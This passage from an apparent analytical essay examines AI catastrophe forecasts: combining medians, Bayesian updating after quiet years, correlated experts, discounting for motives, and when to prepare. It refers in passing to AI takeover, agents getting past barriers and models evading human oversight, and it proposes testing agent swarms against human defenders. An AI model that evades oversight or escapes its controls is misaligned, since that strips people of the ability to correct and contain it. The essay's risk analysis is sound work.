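The LEAP figure is even rougher. It multiplies two medians, the 62% chance that the event happens by 2050 and the 25% chance that, if it does, it happens by 2031. The product of two medians can differ from the median of the panelists' individual products. For example, three panelists might give the event a 90%, 60% and 10% chance of happening by 2050, and a 10%, 25% and 80% chance of coming by 2031 if it does. The medians are 60% and 25%, which multiply to 15%. But the panelists' overall chances of the event by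 2031 are 9%, 15% and 8%, with a median of 9%. Someone with access to the individual answers could calculate the figure properly. Until then, "about 3% a year" could easily mean 2% or 4%.

Even so, the table contains a disagreement that the different definitions can't explain. A catastrophic, irreversible loss of control would almost certainly kill 50 people or cost $100 billion, so it would count as a harmful event under LEAP's definition and can't be more likely than a harmful event of any kind. Yet Christiano gave it a 15% chance in three years, while LEAP's rate implies only about a 9% chance of any harmful event over the same length of time. Either one of these forecasts is wrong by a fair margin, or the LEAP experts, who answered in May and June, would have changed their forecasts a lot after the events of the summer.

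Some statements sound alarming but imply only a small probability. In The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*, Beth Barnes, who heads METR, says that for a young and healthy person an AI catastrophe "just might be your highest mortality risk in the next few years". In rich countries, only about one in a thousand 30-year-olds dies each year from all causes, so her statement would be true if AI had even a 0.1% chance per year of killing that person. Her statement sounds more extreme than Christiano's 4% but requires a much lower probability.

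### What a quiet year should change

Imagine a reader who is evenly split between a fast view, which gives some event a 33% chance each year, and a slow view, which gives it 3%. A year passes and nothing happens. The fast view gave that result a 67% chance and the slow view gave it 97%, so the reader's confidence in the fast view should fall to:

0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 0.97) = 41%

If the event does happen, confidence in the fast view should rise to 0.33 ÷ (0.33 + 0.03), or 92%. One quiet year therefore costs the fast view nine points, while the event would gain it 42. Further quiet years add up:

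| Quiet years in a row | Confidence in the fast view | Reader's chance of the event in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 18% |
| 1 | 41% | 15% |
| 2 | 32% | 13% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 14% | 7% |

If no disaster has happened by autumn 2027, that will not refute Christiano or Amodei. But someone who gives the same high odds of disaster "within a year" five years running, and is wrong each time, deserves very little belief by the end. The table also shows that a reasonable person can stay worried for years. After five years without a disaster, this reader still puts the chance of one in the sixth year at 7%, well above the slow view's 3%.

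A quiet year is weaker evidence against a forecast if the forecast's condition wasn't met. Suppose governments make the companies slow down, and the fast view gives the event only a 10% chance in a slow year. A quiet year then leaves the reader at 48%, almost where they started. Allowing for the condition is fair to the forecaster, but it also gives them an easy excuse. Whoever makes a conditional forecast should therefore say beforehand what would count as slowing down. People could disagree, for example, about whether OpenAI's two-week pause in August was too trivial to count.

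Earlier signs can be more informative than the event's absence, and the best tests are those on which the two sides expect different results. For example, if the chance that outside researchers again find a doubled pace of progress next year is 80% under the fast view and 30% under the slow view, a negative result would cut confidence in the fast view from 50% to 22%. That is a larger drop than two years without the event would justify.

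One such test of Christiano's claim might be to repeat METR's study with the evidence left in. Patel raised another in the interview by asking why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. Companies pay for finished work, so if revenue keeps lagging behind test scores through 2027, that would be some evidence against a rapid transition.

Researchers could test Amodei's claim by releasing a large group of agents into a sealed copy of a big network and asking human defenders to remove them. If the defenders repeatedly removed the agents within hours, his date would look too early. If they failed, his worry would look well founded, even if no real swarm appeared that year.

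Years without a harmful event would barely count against LEAP's estimate of 3% a year, because a forecaster who put the rate at 1% and one who put it at 3% would both expect many such years. A harmful event in 2027 would make a higher rate more likely, but it would be little evidence about takeover unless the AI had got past its controls.

### How many sources really agree

*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree* (Ma, September 2026) paired two people who had worked at Anthropic. They disagree about how the company behaves, which makes their agreement about the danger more interesting. But they had access to many of the same models and heard many of the same arguments, so both could have picked up a mistake common inside the company.

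In November, *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings* (Myle, 2026) presented the two men as reaching the same conclusion. But Hinton was partly repeating what Christiano had told him, and Christiano had just updated his own view based on METR's report. The mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timelines when the interview came out, and he wrote the next day in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that it added "further fuel" to the process. A reader who counts METR, Christiano, Hinton and Häggström as four separate warnings therefore counts some of Anthropic's internal data up to four times.

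News coverage can also make one source look like several, simply by repeating the same text. The Korea Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to give safety measures* (2026) and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026) share whole paragraphs. Both present the six-to-12-month warning as applying only if there is no slowdown, which isn't quite what Amodei wrote. Because the two newspapers printed largely the same article, their agreement on this condition doesn't confirm it.

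If n people's errors all have the same correlation r with one another, their average is as accurate as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent people. At a correlation of 0.6, five forecasters are equivalent to about one and a half independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to fewer than two, so adding people from the same circle barely helps. Nobody has measured r for AI forecasters, but 0.6 is plausible for people who read the same reports and learn from one another.

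Close social ties raise r. Mother Jones reports that Cotra and Christiano are married, so their forecasts should count for little more than one, except where each brings separate evidence. METR disclosed in May that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to the companies' employees. One co-author of its study of Anthropic received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR now requires a researcher in that position to step aside. It takes no money from the companies and said that none of its employees held Anthropic shares at the time.

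It is hard to say which way social ties would bias a report. A researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic might judge its safety record too leniently. Friends who all fear AI might find evidence of acceleration more convincing than strangers would. Social ties are almost no reason to trust METR's measurements less, since other people could in principle repeat them, but they are a reason to trust conclusions that rest on hidden evidence perhaps a fifth less.

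Sceptics' views are not all independent either. Narayanan and Kapoor usually write together, so they should count as one source. LeCun and Marcus distrust language models for overlapping reasons, so if those reasons are wrong, both of them are wrong.

Some comparisons are more independent. LEAP's superforecasters mostly made their reputations outside AI. OpenAI's study used a rival company's data and found a much smaller speed-up than METR's. The *International AI Safety Report* found that current systems could not yet bring about loss of control and, as The Korea Times noted, called the risk "unusually ambiguous". All three lean towards later dates than Christiano's, although LEAP and the safety report came before the summer's incidents.

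### Motives and what they are worth

An expert's motive matters only to the extent that it would lead them to give the same warning if there were no danger. Suppose a reader thinks a danger is 10% likely, and an unbiased expert would warn of it in 80% of cases where it is real and 20% of cases where it isn't. A warning from that expert should raise the reader's estimate to 31%. If there is an even chance that the expert would have given the warning regardless, because warnings bring in money, the estimate should rise only to 14%.

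However, the estimate should not fall below 10%, because even a warning made worthless by the forecaster's motive is not evidence that people are safe. Critics who dismiss a forecast by citing the forecaster's financial interests often forget this. Below, a discount means the share of the rise that the reader ignores, so a 50% discount in the example would leave the estimate at about 20%. The sizes of the discounts are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

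**Commercial interest.** A company head who says its technology may soon be strong enough to seize the internet is also advertising that technology. The Los Angeles Times mentions critics who had dismissed earlier warnings as hype, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. Amodei's request for a slowdown that would delay his own products is evidence against a commercial motive, but it is weaker than it seems, because he argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". The only step he committed Anthropic to taking alone was giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's.

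It seems right to discount his timing by about half, but not his account of the July attack, which other people investigated. LeCun and Huang should get the same treatment when they play down the danger, since each has a business that would benefit. In *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026), Pankit Desai, who runs a cybersecurity company, says the AI companies "need to walk the talk". If Anthropic slowed down while its rivals didn't, most of the discount on his timing should disappear.

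**Share offerings** are harder to interpret. According to The Korea Times, Altman said that OpenAI would wait until next year to sell stock while it focused on safety. Waiting costs money, which makes his concern more believable. But companies also put off share sales when markets look unfavourable, and public fear hurts sales, so the delay should change a reader's view very little either way.

**Campaigning.** In his introduction to the lectures, Wiblin begs listeners to "get off the sidelines" and recommends that they look for jobs working on the problem. Infobae reports a point from the technology site Gizmodo that urgency helps some AI safety groups raise funds, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that. Even an honest campaigner can pick the most frightening of several true facts. A discount of about a quarter is enough for a campaigner's overall judgement, and a fact the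 reader has checked needs no discount.

Selective quotation can strip a prediction of its condition or deadline. A number quoted that way should get no weight until the reader finds the original. After that, the omission is no reason to discount the prediction, because the speaker isn't to blame for the headline. The publisher may also have interests in the subject. Mother Jones, for example, discloses that its parent company has sued OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to check its choice of quotations but not to doubt that people said them.

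**Private information.** Some speakers know more than they can show publicly. In Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, Coxon says that his claims are "not a marketing stunt", and that executives who sound sensible in the press "express fear privately". This is hearsay, but it fits what Mills's unnamed sources told her. It is good evidence of what insiders believe and weaker evidence that they are right. Private knowledge can justify not discounting a claim for the speaker's motives, but it shouldn't give the claim extra weight until someone outside the company confirms it.

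**Warnings from people who resign.** Coxon resigned, and so did Joe Benton of Anthropic's safety team, who wrote that his colleagues feel "trapped in a race". People seldom give up a good job over a danger they don't believe in, so their warnings needn't be discounted for commercial interest. But sincere people can be wrong, and those who resign aren't a representative sample of staff. If one person in 100 at a company of 2,000 overestimates the risk enough to leave, 20 people might sincerely resign. Two resignations are weak evidence of what the other 1,998 people think, and a survey of the whole staff would be much stronger evidence.

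Christiano sits on the board of the foundation that owns 26% of OpenAI's commercial arm, a stake worth about $130 billion when the company restructured, according to OpenAI's *our structure*. Yet he says that the industry, including OpenAI, isn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and he wants the companies to stop improving their algorithms for now. There seems to be no reason to discount his view because of commercial interest. If anything, some people fear the opposite bias. A commenter under *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano, to behave with less integrity.

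He has asked the world to judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results", as Raj reports. His description of the present holds up well by that standard. No one can verify his odds for the coming year yet, and a reader who started at 1% might reasonably move to 3% or 4% on hearing them. Moving to 10% would mean giving his opinion more weight than everything else the reader knew.

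### Acting before anyone knows the date

Someone can think a disaster unlikely and still want to prepare for it, as people do when they insure their houses against fire. Barnes argues in The Irish Times that getting the benefits of AI sooner does not justify even a 1% chance of takeover, and she expects most of the world would agree. Her claim is about how much risk people should accept, so evidence that the risk is 1% rather than 10% would not refute it.

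How soon to start preparing depends on how long preparation takes and how much risk people will accept before it is ready. Say a power company needs a year to install manual backups and accepts a 10% chance that a serious AI-driven attack comes first. If the risk is 21% a year, the total reaches 10% in about five months, so the company is already late. At 5% a year, the total takes about two years to reach 10%, so the company would have to start within one. At 3% a year, it takes about three and a half years, so the company would have to start within two and a half.

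The median dates at those three rates are about 2029, 2040 and 2049. Forecasters whose medians are two decades apart therefore differ by less than three years about when to begin, so the median is the wrong date to use for deciding that. Christiano told Patel that repairing security at the AI companies would take at least months, and possibly six to 12, so much the same reasoning applies to that work as to the backups.

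Preparing early means paying for many false alarms, even when the forecasts are good. If forecasters accurately put the chance of each event at 5%, about 19 in 20 warnings will come to nothing. Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and would halve the damage from a $100 billion event. At LEAP's rate of 3%, it would save an average of $1.5 billion a year, so it is worth buying. But its owners would pay for an average of about 33 years per event, and somebody would call it a waste in almost every one of those years.

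Some of the harm from a false alarm doesn't appear in a budget. If officials shut down a useful service for a threat that never arrives, people are slower to obey the next order. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to 10 years. If he is right, each year of delay would mean deaths that AI could have prevented.

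The case for slowing AI depends mainly on whether a delay would reduce the risk, as a rough calculation shows. If a one-year delay caused a million deaths because cures came later, it would still save lives on average if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000, because there are about 8 billion people. Hardly anyone who takes the risk seriously would think that reduction hard to achieve if slowing down works. But if the delay let a less careful developer take the lead, the risk could just as easily rise by one in 8,000, with no benefit to offset the deaths from later cures. The cryptographer Whitfield Diffie told Das that people who think they can control the speed are "just deluding themselves".

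Amodei adds the requirement that people use the extra time well. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous agents. He believes an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, since today's models misbehave in ways worth studying. This is plausible, but the benefit of a slowdown would then depend on safety research that might not succeed.

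Uncertainty about the date favours precautions that are cheap, easy to reverse or useful anyway. Late last year, the European Commission hired METR, Epoch AI and the testing company EquiStamp to build tools that help its staff judge whether a model might evade human oversight, according to The Irish Times. The Commission could justify that contract without expecting an AI takeover in 2027. Stopping all frontier training for years would need much stronger evidence, both that the yearly risk is high and that stopping would lower it.

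Governments and companies can also tie costly measures to an observed event rather than a date. A developer might promise to halt a training run whenever an agent gets past a working barrier, and to restart only after outsiders have checked the repair. Such a rule causes little disruption if the danger is decades away and takes effect early if the danger is near. It works only if people follow it promptly, which OpenAI's staff failed to do in September.
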